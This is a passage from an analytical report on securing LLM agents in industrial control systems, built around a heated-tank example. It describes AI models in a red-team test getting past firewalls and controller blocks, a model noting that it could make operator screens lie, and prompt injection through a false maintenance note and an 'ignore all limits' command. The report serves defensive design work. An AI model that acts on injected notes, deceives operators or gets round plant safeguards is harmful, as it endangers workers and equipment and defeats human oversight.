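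Help Net Security reports that firewalls and network segmentation slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, that one controller at first rejected a stop command, and that a local setting blocked a remote motor start in one run. The models often found a way around these defences. They mostly relied on default passwords and the devices' normal protocols, so the main change was how quickly one attacker could do the work of several specialists.

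The test is weak evidence about fully autonomous attacks because people approved every exploit and every action with a physical effect. However, an attacker could approve the same steps, so the approvals do little to limit what a person could achieve with such a model.

Booz Allen has described its equipment, its objectives and several of the models' mistakes, but has not named the models. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek trade report, says that the company tested two models from leading providers and calls the findings preliminary. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion piece, points out that Booz Allen chose both the objectives and the environment, and that independent replication would be needed to tell how widely the results apply. The eight successes therefore show what is possible, but can't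 be used to estimate the success rate of attacks on other plants.

Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the result. It advertises more than 500 completed OT security assessments in *OT Cybersecurity for Business*. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen*, the firm published an earlier report on AI attackers at the same time as it launched a product to mislead such attackers. This doesn't make the test wrong, but PLCBench deserves more weight because its researchers published their scoring rules and failures.

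### Attacks outside the laboratory

Attackers already use AI against PLCs. In August 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA issued joint advisory AA26-231A, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). They warned that the targeting extended beyond Siemens and urged all PLC owners to apply the relevant protections. Greig (2026) reported in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* that the attackers, whom the agencies did not identify, searched for PLCs exposed to the internet and used AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring tools.

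The advisory calls this an active threat, but the activity was mainly reconnaissance, development and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks, according to Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*. An AI-written script is also much simpler than an agent that adjusts its actions to the process, as in PLCBench.

Cyberattacks already cause physical harm. Help Net Security reports that over six months in 2026, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI.

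Such cases are rare compared with other cybercrime. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* cites the security vendor Waterfall's count of 57 cyberattacks with physical impact worldwide in 2025. The count can't include attacks that victims kept secret. The total alone also doesn't show how many attackers manipulated a PLC, because an attack on office computers can interrupt a physical service too, as in the Colonial Pipeline ransomware case.

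The low number could mean that physical attacks are difficult, or that few capable attackers want to carry them out. Forrester analyst Paddy Harrington told TechTarget that organised criminals usually want money and see little profit in hurting people. If motive has been the main limit, better AI tools will make less difference to those groups, but they could greatly help a small group that wants to cause harm and lacks the skill. A count from 2025 doesn't show which explanation is right, and it is a poor basis for predicting attacks that use the models of late 2026.

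### From access to damage

Even "sustained physical impact" in PLCBench falls short of damage, since keeping a tank more than 85% full for 30 seconds would usually harm nothing. If the heated tank in the example plant warms by 1 °C per minute, 30 seconds of extra steam raises its temperature by only 0.5 °C, while a rise from 70 °C to 78 °C takes eight minutes. To ruin a batch, an attacker has to keep control long enough for the process to respond, and several things can prevent that.

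Process knowledge used to be one of the larger obstacles. An attacker who can change a PLC's values still has to find out which ones matter, how the equipment will respond and which combinations are harmful. PLCBench's agents worked out part of this by changing values and checking the response. Models are less reliable when they have to plan without that feedback. The security firm Frenos found that three leading commercial models wrote workable plans for attacks on water and power systems in about 90% of attempts, but that models sometimes left out a critical step or assumed access they didn't have (Yeni Şafak, *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*). Human attackers are also studying how plants work. Dragos, another security firm, says that several groups that previously only explored OT networks now map control loops (TechTarget).

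Interlocks are automatic rules that block an action or force a safe one under set conditions, such as closing the steam valve when the tank is empty. All four PLCBench processes had interlocks, but the agents still reached their goals in 75 runs. The harmful conditions either began below the limits that triggered the interlocks or involved a combination that no single limit covered. The example tank can also reach harmful conditions below its 95 °C trip. An agent that can write to the PLC may also be able to change interlocks stored there as ordinary values.

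An operator can notice a problem, stop the steam and switch to manual control, but PLCBench did not test this. In Booz Allen's test, one model recognised that its access would let it "make the operator screens lie", although Eurasia Review notes that this was an inference and that no operator was deceived. The tactic is realistic, since US agencies reported in April 2026 that Iran-affiliated attackers had changed the data on operators' displays, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Advisory on AI-Generated Attacks on Siemens PLCs*. An independent thermometer would help the tank's operator in this case too.

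A safety instrumented system is the strongest of these barriers as long as it is truly separate from the PLC. PLCBench had no such system, so its success rates do not apply to one. But attackers can target these systems too, as they did with the Triton malware, and each system protects only against the hazards its designers considered. For example, a temperature limit on the tank will not prevent an overflow.

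The chance of damage depends on all these steps:

chance of damage = chance of access × chance of a harmful change, given access × chance that nothing stops it in time

PLCBench estimates the middle term for laboratory processes. Nobody has measured the last term for an LLM agent in a working plant, so any single percentage for the whole chain would be a guess.

### What each grade puts at risk in the example plant

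It is more useful to estimate the worst outcome at each authority grade. The table assumes that an attacker fully controls the tank agent but can use only the agent's own tools, and that the safety instrumented system still works.

| Authority grade | What the attacker could do | Worst plausible result | What could still prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Copy recipes and process records, or give staff a false summary | Lost trade secrets, a missed fault, and information that helps a later attack | An account limited to the records the agent needs |
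| Advise | Propose a wrong setpoint with a convincing reason | A spoiled batch each time an operator accepts | An operator who compares the proposal with the recipe |
| Trigger an approved routine | Start a cleaning cycle at the wrong time, or again and again | Ruined product and an idle tank; injury if someone is working on the equipment | Checks inside the routine, and a local switch that blocks remote starts |
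| Write setpoints directly | Hold the tank at a wrong temperature below 95 °C | Every batch spoiled until someone notices | Limits outside the agent, product tests and an independent thermometer |
| Write any PLC value | Change valves, the mixer and interlocks as well as the setpoint | Overflow, damaged equipment or injury from a hazard that the safety system doesn't cover | Physical safeguards, a separate safety system and people on site |

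The last row is a wider form of direct writing. An agent whose only tool changes one setpoint can do far less harm than an agent that can write anything to the same PLC. Both would count as direct writers, so an assessor needs to list the exact values that each can change.

For this tank, a badly protected approved routine could be more dangerous than a setpoint tool limited to 60 to 80 °C, even though the routine has a lower grade. The routine's steps are tested, but the tests may be valid only if the tank is empty and nobody has a hand in the mixer. A mixer that starts during maintenance could injure a technician, whereas a spoiled batch only costs money.

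The harm depends on how long detection takes. Suppose the plant makes two batches a day and gets laboratory results for each one the next day. As a rough estimate, an attacker who controls the setpoint could spoil two to four batches before the first bad result arrives. An attacker who can only give advice would have to persuade an operator each time. If the operators reject half of the wrong proposals, the expected loss falls to between one and two batches.

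False records could cost more than the overheating. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical factory whose machines survive an intrusion but whose customers can't trust the inspection records for its parts. If the tank agent's historian account can write as well as read, the plant may have to hold every batch made since the last date it can trust the data. If that date was 30 days ago, the plant would hold 60 batches, even if the attacker had overheated only two. This loss could occur even at the read-only or advisory grade, because it depends on a badly configured account and doesn't require a path to the PLC.

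The plant's grades do not restrict an intruder's agent. If that agent reaches a PLC that accepts unauthenticated commands, the last row of the table applies, even if the plant's own agent can only read. Keeping the tank agent at the advisory grade limits the harm that agent can do, but it does not stop an intruder from commanding the PLC from a laptop elsewhere on the network that has an open route to it.

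## Limiting permissions and checking actions before they reach the machine

The tank agent's advisory grade limits harm only if something other than the model enforces it. An instruction such as "never change a setpoint" is only text in the prompt, and the model may not follow it. If the agent has no tool for writing setpoints, or if a separate program rejects every value above 80 °C, the limit holds whatever the model outputs.

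Some laboratories already run agents this way. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an agent that writes recipes for a machine that coats mirrors with very thin layers. The agent has no safety logic of its own. The machine's control application limits what the agent can do, so the agent's powers are "bounded by construction rather than by instruction".

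*APEXA* (2026) describes an agent that helps run experiments at a synchrotron, a large X-ray source, and can move its motors. Before any motor command goes out, server code runs five fixed checks, which cover limit switches, permitted positions, moves of more than half the motor's range, speed, and how long a motor may keep moving. The researchers tried 50 hazardous scenarios with each of four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and no unsafe command got through in the 200 tests. Some scenarios used prompt injection, such as an order to ignore all limits and move to position 999.

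A correct rule of this kind will reject position 999 from any model, including future ones, so nobody has to estimate how often a model would send such a command. But the rule blocks only the commands it covers, so a harmful move of 49% of the motor's range would pass the check for large moves.

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of LLMs in control systems, finds no guarantees when an LLM controls a process directly. It finds the best trade-off when a proven controller runs the process and the LLM only adjusts the controller's parameters within explicit bounds. An example would be a PLC that holds a tank's temperature while an agent suggests setpoints within a narrow band.

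### Five layers of permission

*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026), written by engineers at Microsoft, gives the most detailed account of such limits in daily use. It describes the controls on more than 20 AI agents that help run a major cloud provider's network, presumably Microsoft's own. Each request has to pass five layers, any of which can block it. The last column of the table applies the same idea to the tank.

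| Layer | Example from Malik and colleagues | Possible rule for the tank agent |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | The account must belong to an approved security group | The agent has its own account, separate from any operator's |
| Tool | The agent may use the network map but not the service that reaches devices | It may use the historian but not the setpoint server |
| Function | It may read a device's details but not update its configuration | It may read temperatures but not edit or export records |
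| Parameter | It may not act on systems whose names begin with "prod" | It may request data for this tank only |
| Context | It may act only during an active incident, on at most 10 devices | It may make one proposal for each scheduled batch |

The software also hides any tool that an agent isn't supposed to use. Agents still regularly tried to call tools outside their scope because the models had hallucinated abilities. Malik and colleagues therefore refuse every call that the rules do not expressly allow, since to list the forbidden calls instead, they would have to predict what the models might make up.

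They also found that limiting which functions an agent may call was too coarse without also limiting the parameters. An agent that may query any device can map the whole network without changing anything. Similarly, the tank agent could use a read-only tool to collect every recipe in the plant.

Malik and colleagues' parameter rules match patterns of text, which is a weakness. A rule against names that begin with "prod" would miss a production system with a different name. They concede that patterns can't express every condition. For example, a plant would need a rule such as "no hotter than today's recipe allows," which requires a program that looks up the recipe.

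The team that runs each tool writes the rules for it, and other people review every change. After the company moved from a central arrangement to this one, the median time to change a rule fell from 5.3 days to 0.8. In a plant, the process engineer who knows why the tank is limited to 80 °C could set that limit. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that each team then needs enough security knowledge to write sound rules.

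### Acting on behalf of a person

An agent in this system never acts on its own authority. Each request carries the identity of the person who delegated the task as well as the agent's own identity, and the software works out what they may do together:

allowed = (person's permissions) ∩ (agent's permissions) ∩ (current context)

The symbol ∩ means that an action must appear on every list. If a process engineer may edit recipes but the tank agent may only read them, the agent can't edit a recipe on the engineer's behalf. If the agent may read data from every tank but a trainee may see data from only one, the agent can show the trainee only that tank's data.

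This rule prevents people from using an agent to exceed their own permissions, and it gives investigators a named person to start with. That person may not have wanted the action, however. An operator may ask for an ordinary proposal and receive one that a poisoned note has changed.

The person also needs an active session, which Malik and colleagues list as a problem for incidents outside working hours. A plant that runs all night might leave a supervisor logged in permanently, and every request would then carry that supervisor's authority. If a whole control-room shift shares one login, it would be hard to tell from the identity who had made each request.

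### Writing only through approved routines

Malik and colleagues don't let agents write to network devices or the core platform. An agent that finds a problem can request one of more than 60 approved routines, called playbooks, each with its own limited write permission.

Riskier changes have additional requirements. Configuration changes need elevated access that expires after at most eight hours, and an agent can make them only through a routine. Changes to production systems need approval from several people, and an agent can't request that approval, however well it has performed.

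In one of the paper's tables, the agents can write to telemetry and office systems, subject to the rules for each tool, although another table describes them as read-only everywhere. They can't move a valve with this access, but it can still matter, for example if false summaries enter the tank's batch log.

To protect the plant, a routine must also prevent the agent from passing it a harmful value. For the tank, the safest version would accept only a batch number. It would then fetch the setpoint from the production management system, confirm that the tank contained the right product, and start heating. The agent could still request the wrong batch, but it couldn't request a temperature of 92 °C.

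The drawback is that the agent can no longer improve the setpoint. If operators want it to make small corrections, the routine could accept adjustments of up to 2 °C from the recipe. The agent would then write to the setpoint directly, though only within a narrow range.

### Eight months without an unauthorised write

Malik and colleagues report no unauthorised writes in eight months of use. Over the same period, the system detected 47 attempts to gain more access than the rules allowed and blocked them all. It wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations, or one to two a day at the reported rate of 450 agent operations daily. A permission check took 3.2 milliseconds on average.

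Forty-seven blocks out of 47 don't establish a failure rate of zero. The largest failure rate p that is still compatible with the result at the 95% confidence level comes from

(1 − p)⁴⁷ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.06

If each attempt had a 6% chance of success, an attacker who made 11 independent attempts would have about an even chance of getting through at least once. The 47 attempts may not have been independent, since an agent that hallucinates the same tool ten times has tested the system roughly once. Malik and colleagues don't say how many came from attackers and how many from agents' mistakes.

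The count also leaves out undetected attempts, and successful attempts are the most likely to go undetected. The figure for unauthorised writes has the same gap, because a harmful write that the rules mistakenly allowed would look authorised. These figures also come from the system's own designers.

All of this took place on cloud network equipment, not in a factory. A misconfigured network device can cut off millions of users, but engineers can often restore the earlier configuration, whereas they can't undo the damage to an overheated batch. The agents also reach devices only through a proxy that checks the identity of each requester. A plant whose PLC accepts commands from anyone would have to put a comparable gateway in front of it and close every other route to it.

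Malik and colleagues say they have not fully solved the problem of trust between agents when one agent's output becomes another's input. One agent can pass a false claim to the next while both stay within their permissions.

### Ranges and rates of change

An agent with permission to change a setpoint can still choose a bad one, so the plant also needs to check the value. The simplest check is a fixed range. For the tank, a gateway or the PLC could reject any setpoint outside 60 to 80 °C.

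An attacker can get around a limit on the size of each change by taking several small steps. If the gateway allows changes of up to 2 °C at least ten minutes apart, a hijacked agent could raise the tank's setpoint from 70 to 78 °C in four steps over 30 minutes. Joo and Kim addressed this on their air-handling plant by also limiting the change per hour and in total. For the tank, a total limit of 3 °C per batch would keep the agent from raising the setpoint above 73 °C.

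After each write, Joo and Kim's program also reads the value back from the plant, which would reveal a write that failed or was immediately overwritten by something else. It records the command whether or not it went through.

These limits work better when measured from the current product's recipe than from the previous batch. A limit measured from the previous batch would block a legitimate switch from a 60 °C product to an 80 °C product. Measuring from the recipe also catches more errors. A fixed range of 60 to 80 °C, wide enough for every product, would allow 78 °C for a 70 °C batch, but a limit of 2 °C either side of the recipe would refuse it. The gateway should get the recipe directly from the production management system, because an agent that supplied both the proposed temperature and the recipe could make them match.

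Actions that stay within a machine's limits can still produce a bad product. The safety layer in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* checks machine limits but has no model of the coating process, so it can allow a recipe that produces a useless mirror. Some process rules, including those on layer thickness and how fast power may rise, exist only as written policy, with no interlock to enforce them. Nobody has tested the safety layer against deliberate attack.

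### What Device Context Protocol checks, and where

Many sensors, lamps and small actuators contain chips with too little memory for MCP. *Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026) proposes a smaller protocol for them, with safety checks built into the description of each device. The description lists the device's functions, the type, unit and permitted range of each value, and the permission a caller needs. A function can also offer a dry run, which returns the expected result without changing anything.

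These checks run in a program called the Bridge, on the computer between the LLM and the device. The device treats every message it receives as already approved by the Bridge. It can verify a signature on each message, but this is optional, and without it anyone who gains access to the connection between the Bridge and the device can send unchecked commands. Yang accepts this weakness to keep the device's software small.

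Yang tested the checks on a smart lamp with functions to set its brightness, change its text label and reboot it. Five models from four vendors received adversarial prompts and produced 675 tool calls. The caller had no permission to reboot the lamp, but 138 of the calls tried to do so. The Bridge refused all of them. Validation based on ordinary MCP tool descriptions refused none, because those descriptions have no field for a caller's permissions.

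The Bridge also blocked 125 of 160 calls that resulted from prompt injection, or 78%. In most of these calls, the model had copied the attacker's text into the lamp's label, and the Bridge blocked those that broke its rules on label length or format. Yang had added these rules after an earlier version failed to block the same kind of attack, so the test partly measures how well the rules block the kind of attack they were written for.

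For the tank, a declared range would stop 92 °C and a missing permission would stop a change to the mixer. Declaring the unit is less reliable. The model can see that the tank expects degrees Celsius, but the Bridge can't detect a Fahrenheit figure that falls within the range. The protocol also doesn't yet limit how often a caller may use a permission, so it wouldn't prevent a series of small steps. It is designed for small devices rather than PLCs, and Yang didn't test it in a factory or with the leading closed models.

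### Simulating an action before carrying it out

A range check evaluates one value at a time, but some hazards come from a combination of values, such as a tank that is both too full and too hot. A simulation can test the combined effect before the plant carries out the action.

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) describes an LLM agent that proposes new targets every five minutes for a simulated distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. A program tries the targets on a copy of the column and checks nine limits before the ordinary controllers receive them. In conditions where the unchecked agent tended to abandon its target, the check reduced the 95th-percentile error from 11.5 to 0.77.

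The check also prevented some normal operation. Of its 590 interventions, 534 arose because the product specification lay exactly on a safety limit, so even sensible proposals failed. A plant running an 80 °C recipe against an 80 °C limit would probably have the same problem. Its engineers would need to leave a margin between the two, or operators would soon want to switch the check off.

*An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) describes a framework for machines that process continuous sheets of material. The framework simulates every change an LLM suggests and rejects any that would break limits or cause abrupt changes in motor torque. It also rejects changes that are safe but would make control worse, a problem an experienced operator would notice but a range check would miss.

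Gopali and colleagues' Neuro-Agentic Control is a less convincing example. It uses recorded data from a water-treatment testbed, with disturbances added to a tank's level readings. When the forecast level exceeds 1,000 mm, an LLM proposes three ways to drain the tank. The program subtracts the expected effect of each from the forecast and chooses the one that gives the lowest peak level. The researchers compared Google's TimesFM forecasting model with two older types of model, LSTM and TCN, over 15 trials each.

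| Forecasting model | Trials with a forecast breach | Breaches prevented | Share of all 15 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM (Neuro-Agentic Control) | 8 | 5 | 33.3% |
| LSTM | 4 | 4 | 26.7% |
| TCN | 6 | 2 | 13.3% |

Neuro-Agentic Control's lead over LSTM is one trial out of 15, which could easily be chance. The percentages also include trials in which the forecast showed no breach to prevent. In trials with a predicted breach, LSTM prevented all four and Neuro-Agentic Control prevented five of eight. Neither comparison is fair, because each version used its own forecasts and the predicted breaches differed.

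"Prevented" means only that the adjusted forecast stayed below 1,000 mm. Neither a real tank nor a separate simulator confirmed the result. Two of the three kinds of disturbance imitated a biased or noisy sensor. If the real level had been normal despite the faulty reading, draining the tank would have been a mistake but would still have counted as a success.

Gopali and colleagues emphasise that the system executed no physically invalid action. It rejected 16 proposals, but it would have rejected 16 however good they were, because it chose one of three in each of eight trials. They report that the LLM sometimes proposed adding water to a tank that was about to overflow, a dangerous error that the system's feasibility rule against positive flow would catch without any forecast.

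### Keeping the safety system out of reach

A safety instrumented system protects against an agent only if the agent can't alter it. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) places LLM agents below interlocks, safety instrumented systems and operator procedures, and gives the LLM no authority to execute anything. No account or tool available to the agent should be able to change the tank's 95 °C trip.

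The other limits need the same protection. If the PLC stores the 60 to 80 °C range as ordinary values, an agent that can write any value to the PLC can widen the range and then change the setpoint. Engineers can put the range in a part of the program that changes only when someone loads new code, or in a gateway that the agent's account can't configure.

### What an approver needs to see

Many designs rely on a person to catch whatever the automatic checks miss. *Human-in-the-loop and large language models in smart manufacturing* (Sadeqi Bajestani, Mun and Kim, 2026) reviewed 180 articles, 76 of which applied LLMs or other generative AI in manufacturing. It found that operators mostly act as "prompt-givers or passive supervisors", and that few studies define how a person's judgement should affect the system.

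For decisions with serious consequences, the approver should see how risky the action is and which data, limits and rules led to the recommendation. The approver should be able to reject the action, delay it or ask for clarification. The system should also record the prompt, the model version, the proposed action and who approved it.

The model's explanation is not enough for an operator to judge a proposed change to the tank's temperature if the model relied on a false note. The approval screen should therefore also show the note's original wording, the recipe's setpoint, the difference between that setpoint and the proposed one, and a reading from a second thermometer. Ordinary software, rather than the model, should supply this information.

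The approval should also cover only one exact action. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) describes a PLC programming assistant that can't load code onto the controller until an engineer confirms it. That confirmation is more useful if it applies only to the version of the code the engineer read. According to *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, another laboratory system uses a separate permission token for each operation, and a person issues the token by hand if the operation is sensitive. A token for a 70 °C command would then not authorize a 78 °C command.

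### When approval becomes a habit

Even a good approval screen only works if the operator has time to read it. The tank agent makes two proposals a day, so an operator can easily spend five minutes on each. If the plant had 50 tanks and each agent asked for approval every ten minutes, one operator would receive 300 requests an hour and have 12 seconds for each.

Sadeqi Bajestani and colleagues warn that operators who oversee a system can become fatigued or indecisive, or accept its recommendations without real scrutiny. They expect inexperienced operators to be particularly at risk, since they may not know enough to recognise a bad recommendation or may trust the system too much. This is a problem for plants that want an LLM agent to make up for the loss of retiring experienced staff, because the remaining operators would be the least able to check it.

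An agent's good performance can also weaken the operators' check. If the tank agent makes one mistake in 200 batches, operators will see about 100 days of correct proposals for each wrong one. Approving without looking will seem reasonable for most of that time, but an attacker needs only one careless approval.

A plant can measure how well approval works by occasionally inserting a wrong proposal, blocked from reaching the equipment, and counting how many the operators reject. This takes a fairly large number of tests, because if operators caught 18 of 20, their true miss rate could still be nearly a third.

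Matching the checking to the risk can reduce the workload. Sadeqi Bajestani and colleagues suggest always running high-risk recommendations through simulation and giving low-risk ones lighter checks. They would also introduce agents in stages. An agent would begin by explaining anomalies and summarising logs offline, then make recommendations that a digital twin has tested, and only later trigger selected low-risk changes by itself. The proposal is sensible, but they present it as an unvalidated concept and give no figures for how many errors operators would catch.

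### The 92 °C proposal at each check

The contractor's note falsely claimed that the tank's sensor read 22 degrees too high, so the agent proposed 92 °C for a 70 °C recipe. The table shows how each check would handle that proposal, and how it would handle 78 °C, which the agent would propose if the claimed error were 8 degrees. It treats each check separately, as if the others had let the value through.

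| Check | Proposal of 92 °C | Proposal of 78 °C |
|---|---|---|
| No tool for writing setpoints | The agent can't send the value but can still recommend it | Same |
| Five layers of permission | Nothing to refuse, since the agent may read notes and make proposals | Same |
| Routine that looks up the recipe | Heats the tank to 70 °C | Same |
| Fixed range of 60 to 80 °C | Refuses | Accepts |
| Band of 2 °C around the recipe | Refuses | Refuses |
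| Simulation | Refuses only if it uses the recipe as a limit and ignores the note | Same |
| Operator's approval | Likely to reject a value outside the normal range | Depends on whether the screen shows the recipe |
| Safety instrumented system | Does nothing unless the temperature overshoots to 95 °C | Does nothing |

The permission layers don't help here because the agent never exceeds its permissions. It reads a note it is allowed to read and makes the kind of proposal it is supposed to make. The operator then types the number into the supervisory software under their own account, so the permission system never checks the write.

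For the same reason, a range check inside the agent's tools would miss the number the operator types. The check has to be on the path that every setpoint takes to the PLC, whether the setpoint comes from an agent, an operator or an intruder who has taken over the operator's screen.

The simulation's result depends on its assumptions. If it assumes the sensor is accurate, it predicts 92 °C in the tank. If someone has entered the contractor's claim as a correction, it predicts an actual temperature of 70 °C and approves the proposal as exactly right.

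Adding checks helps less when they rely on the same information. Suppose the simulation and the operator each miss 10% of wrong setpoints. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of wrong setpoints will get past both. If the same false note misleads both, as many as 10% could. Limiting setpoints to a band around the recipe is a more independent check because it does not use the note.

It would also reject 92 °C if the note were true. A sensor reading 22 degrees too high would show 70 °C when the liquid was at 48 °C, so the batch would be underheated unless someone raised the setpoint. The plant should still accept the rejection and fix the sensor before starting the batch, because the PLC's own high-temperature alarms would also be off by 22 degrees.

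## Applying the standards, monitoring the agent and keeping a way to stop it

All these checks need upkeep once the agent is in service, because sensors drift, vendors replace models, and engineers who know why a limit exists change jobs. US and allied agencies have published guidance on much of this work since late 2025, and an older industrial standard covers the network around the agent.

### What the agencies ask of operators

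The most relevant official document is the voluntary guide to AI in OT that CISA and its partners published on 3 December 2025. It covers machine learning, LLMs and AI agents. Its four principles are to understand AI, decide whether the plant needs it, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and a way to fail safely.

CISA wants operators to first check whether an established technology would meet the need. For the tank, the recipe already supplies a setpoint, so the agent would have to improve the product enough to justify the added risk.

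If the plant goes ahead, CISA prefers that the plant push data out to the AI system without giving it a standing connection back in. The historian could copy its records to a server outside the control network, where the agent would read them. A hijacked agent would then have no network route to the PLC, though it could still mislead the operator. An agent that writes setpoints can't work this way because it needs an inbound connection. CISA doesn't rule such agents out, but it asks operators to limit active control without a human in the loop and warns that problems can escalate before anyone notices.

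Some OT products now come with AI built in. CISA advises buyers to use the contract to require the vendor to disclose the AI features and where the model runs, report any sign that the AI can give improper advice, and let the operator switch those features off.

The guide gives less advice on LLM agents specifically. CISA names prompt injection as a risk but gives no defence specific to it. It also concedes that current international AI standards mostly suit IT, and that nobody yet knows whether tools for explaining a model's decisions would be adequate in OT. Plant operators could follow all of this advice and still have to work out for themselves how to handle a contractor's false note.

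Many plants may not have reached that point. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports on a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Of the AI systems already operating in respondents' plants, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. Respondents didn't know whether another 26% could. These systems usually combine an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor's equipment, and no single party documents what the combination can do. The survey covers AI of all kinds, so the share of LLM agents that can write to control systems could be quite different.

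### Zero trust and secure connections

Zero trust is a security approach that assumes an intruder may already be inside the network, so it checks the identity of every user, device and message. The US National Security Agency (NSA) published a sheet on applying it to OT on 8 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology*, the sheet is mainly for defence and national security systems, and the announcement set no deadline. ExecutiveGov reports that the NSA sees AI in OT as both a source of new attack surfaces and a tool for attackers.

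Under zero trust, the tank's gateway would verify the agent's identity with each request instead of accepting anything from the agent's server. That would stop an impostor, but a hijacked agent would pass because its identity is genuine.

Zero trust practices designed for offices don't transfer directly to a plant. In CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), five US agencies and departments call applying them across the board "neither reasonable nor feasible". Active scans of many older devices can put production at risk. A plant can start more gently by running a new gateway in monitoring-only mode and tightening its rules gradually, as a speaker from the vendor Ping Identity suggested in MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure*.

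The January 2026 principles for secure OT connectivity apply at an earlier stage. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre led the work, with CISA, the FBI and other partners. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Agencies Release New Guidance to Secure Industrial Networks* describes their aim as building security into a connection when engineers design it. Plants usually add connections for useful purposes, such as remote monitoring and predictive maintenance, and running an agent is another. The tank's engineers should therefore decide what the agent's link may carry before they install the link.

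NIST released a new draft of its OT security guide on 21 September 2026, with comments due by 30 November, according to Eurasia Review's *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File*. An industry coalition has also asked CISA for binding rules, as Greig (2026) reports in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, but these would cover only OT that federal agencies own.

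### Zones and conduits

The International Society of Automation (ISA) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. In these standards, a zone is a group of equipment with the same security needs, and a conduit is a permitted link between zones. Engineers block all other traffic between zones.

Part 3-2 of the series explains how to divide a plant in this way and assess the risk to each zone and conduit. Engineers then choose a target security level from 1 to 4, based on the attacker they want to withstand. Level 1 covers accidental misuse, level 2 deliberate attacks with simple means, level 3 sophisticated attacks with moderate resources, and level 4 sophisticated attacks with extensive resources. AI may make these levels harder to apply, because Booz Allen's test suggests that a model can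 give one attacker the skills of several specialists.

The table shows a possible set of conduits for the tank. The third exists only if the plant lets the agent write setpoints.

| Conduit | What it permits | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| PLC and supervisory software to historian | Readings and alarms | Commands from the historian to the PLC |
| Historian and recipe system to agent | Records, notes and recipes for this tank | Edits to records, data about other tanks |
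| Agent to PLC, through a gateway | One setpoint between 60 and 80 °C | Other values and functions |

The safety instrumented system has its own zone, with no conduit to the agent.

### A permitted link with a harmful request

People disagree about how far this standard protects a plant that uses AI. A past president of the ISA has argued that plants following it have little to fear from embedded AI. Research reviews, however, argue that existing frameworks were not made for autonomous decision-makers.

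Recent attacks partly support the past president's view. The coalition that wants binding rules cites attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. According to Greig, many of the affected devices should never have been on the internet, had default passwords or no passwords, and shared a network with unrelated equipment. A plant that followed IEC 62443 would have dealt with all three weaknesses.

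If the tank agent is allowed to write setpoints, a false note could lead it to request 78 °C for a 70 °C recipe. The conduit would deliver the request because it comes from the right server with valid credentials, in the correct format and within the permitted range. The zones would still limit the damage by keeping the agent from reaching the mixer, the other tanks or the 95 °C trip, but the batch would be lost.

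Permitted links were a risk before LLMs. Eurasia Review gives the example of an engineering workstation, which must be able to program a controller, so anyone who takes over the workstation can program the controller too. But the attacker first has to compromise the computer or steal a login, and IEC 62443 has many controls against both. The best argument for the review's position is that an attacker may only need to write a maintenance note to misuse the agent, even when every password and firewall rule works as intended.

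The standard can still accommodate the agent if the risk assessment is thorough. An engineer who works out the most harmful request each conduit would permit will find the 78 °C case and can restrict the allowed values to a narrow band around the recipe. The past president is therefore probably right about a plant that treats its agent as potentially hostile, but too optimistic about one that only draws the boundaries. The claim is also more likely to hold for a model that only classifies readings inside a single device than for an agent that reads text from outsiders and writes to a PLC.

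Ghanem (2026), in *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks*, simulates a small manufacturer with 12 PLCs, divided into zones under Part 3-2. An attacker with AI help steals a login and tries to change a PLC. With ordinary segmentation, logging and access control, 24.7% of attacks reached the process. Extra monitoring of remote access and the engineering workstation cut this to 13.1%, and a defence that adjusted itself to the evidence cut it to 3.3%. These figures depend on the simulator's assumptions, and the attacker was an intruder rather than a hijacked agent, but they suggest that a plant needs to monitor its permitted links as well as define them.

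### What to log

CISA asks operators to log an AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity distinct from any ordinary user or machine. An advisory agent needs a further record, because the operator types the setpoint and the supervisory software records the operator's name. An investigator who saw only the software's log would conclude that the operator chose 78 °C. The plant can avoid this by numbering each proposal and storing the number with the resulting setpoint change.

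For each run of the tank agent, the log should contain:

- the full text the model received, with the source of each part;
- the versions of the model, its standing instructions and its tool descriptions;
- every tool call, with the result or refusal;
- the proposal, and the person who accepted or rejected it;
- the value that the PLC received, taken from the PLC or gateway.

If the contractor's note turns out to be false, an investigator can search the logs for its wording and find every proposal it may have influenced. Storage should not be much of an obstacle, since even at a megabyte of text per run, two runs a day would produce less than a gigabyte a year. The agent must not be able to edit these logs, and the plant should keep them at least as long as the agent keeps its memory, because a false summary could affect a batch months later.

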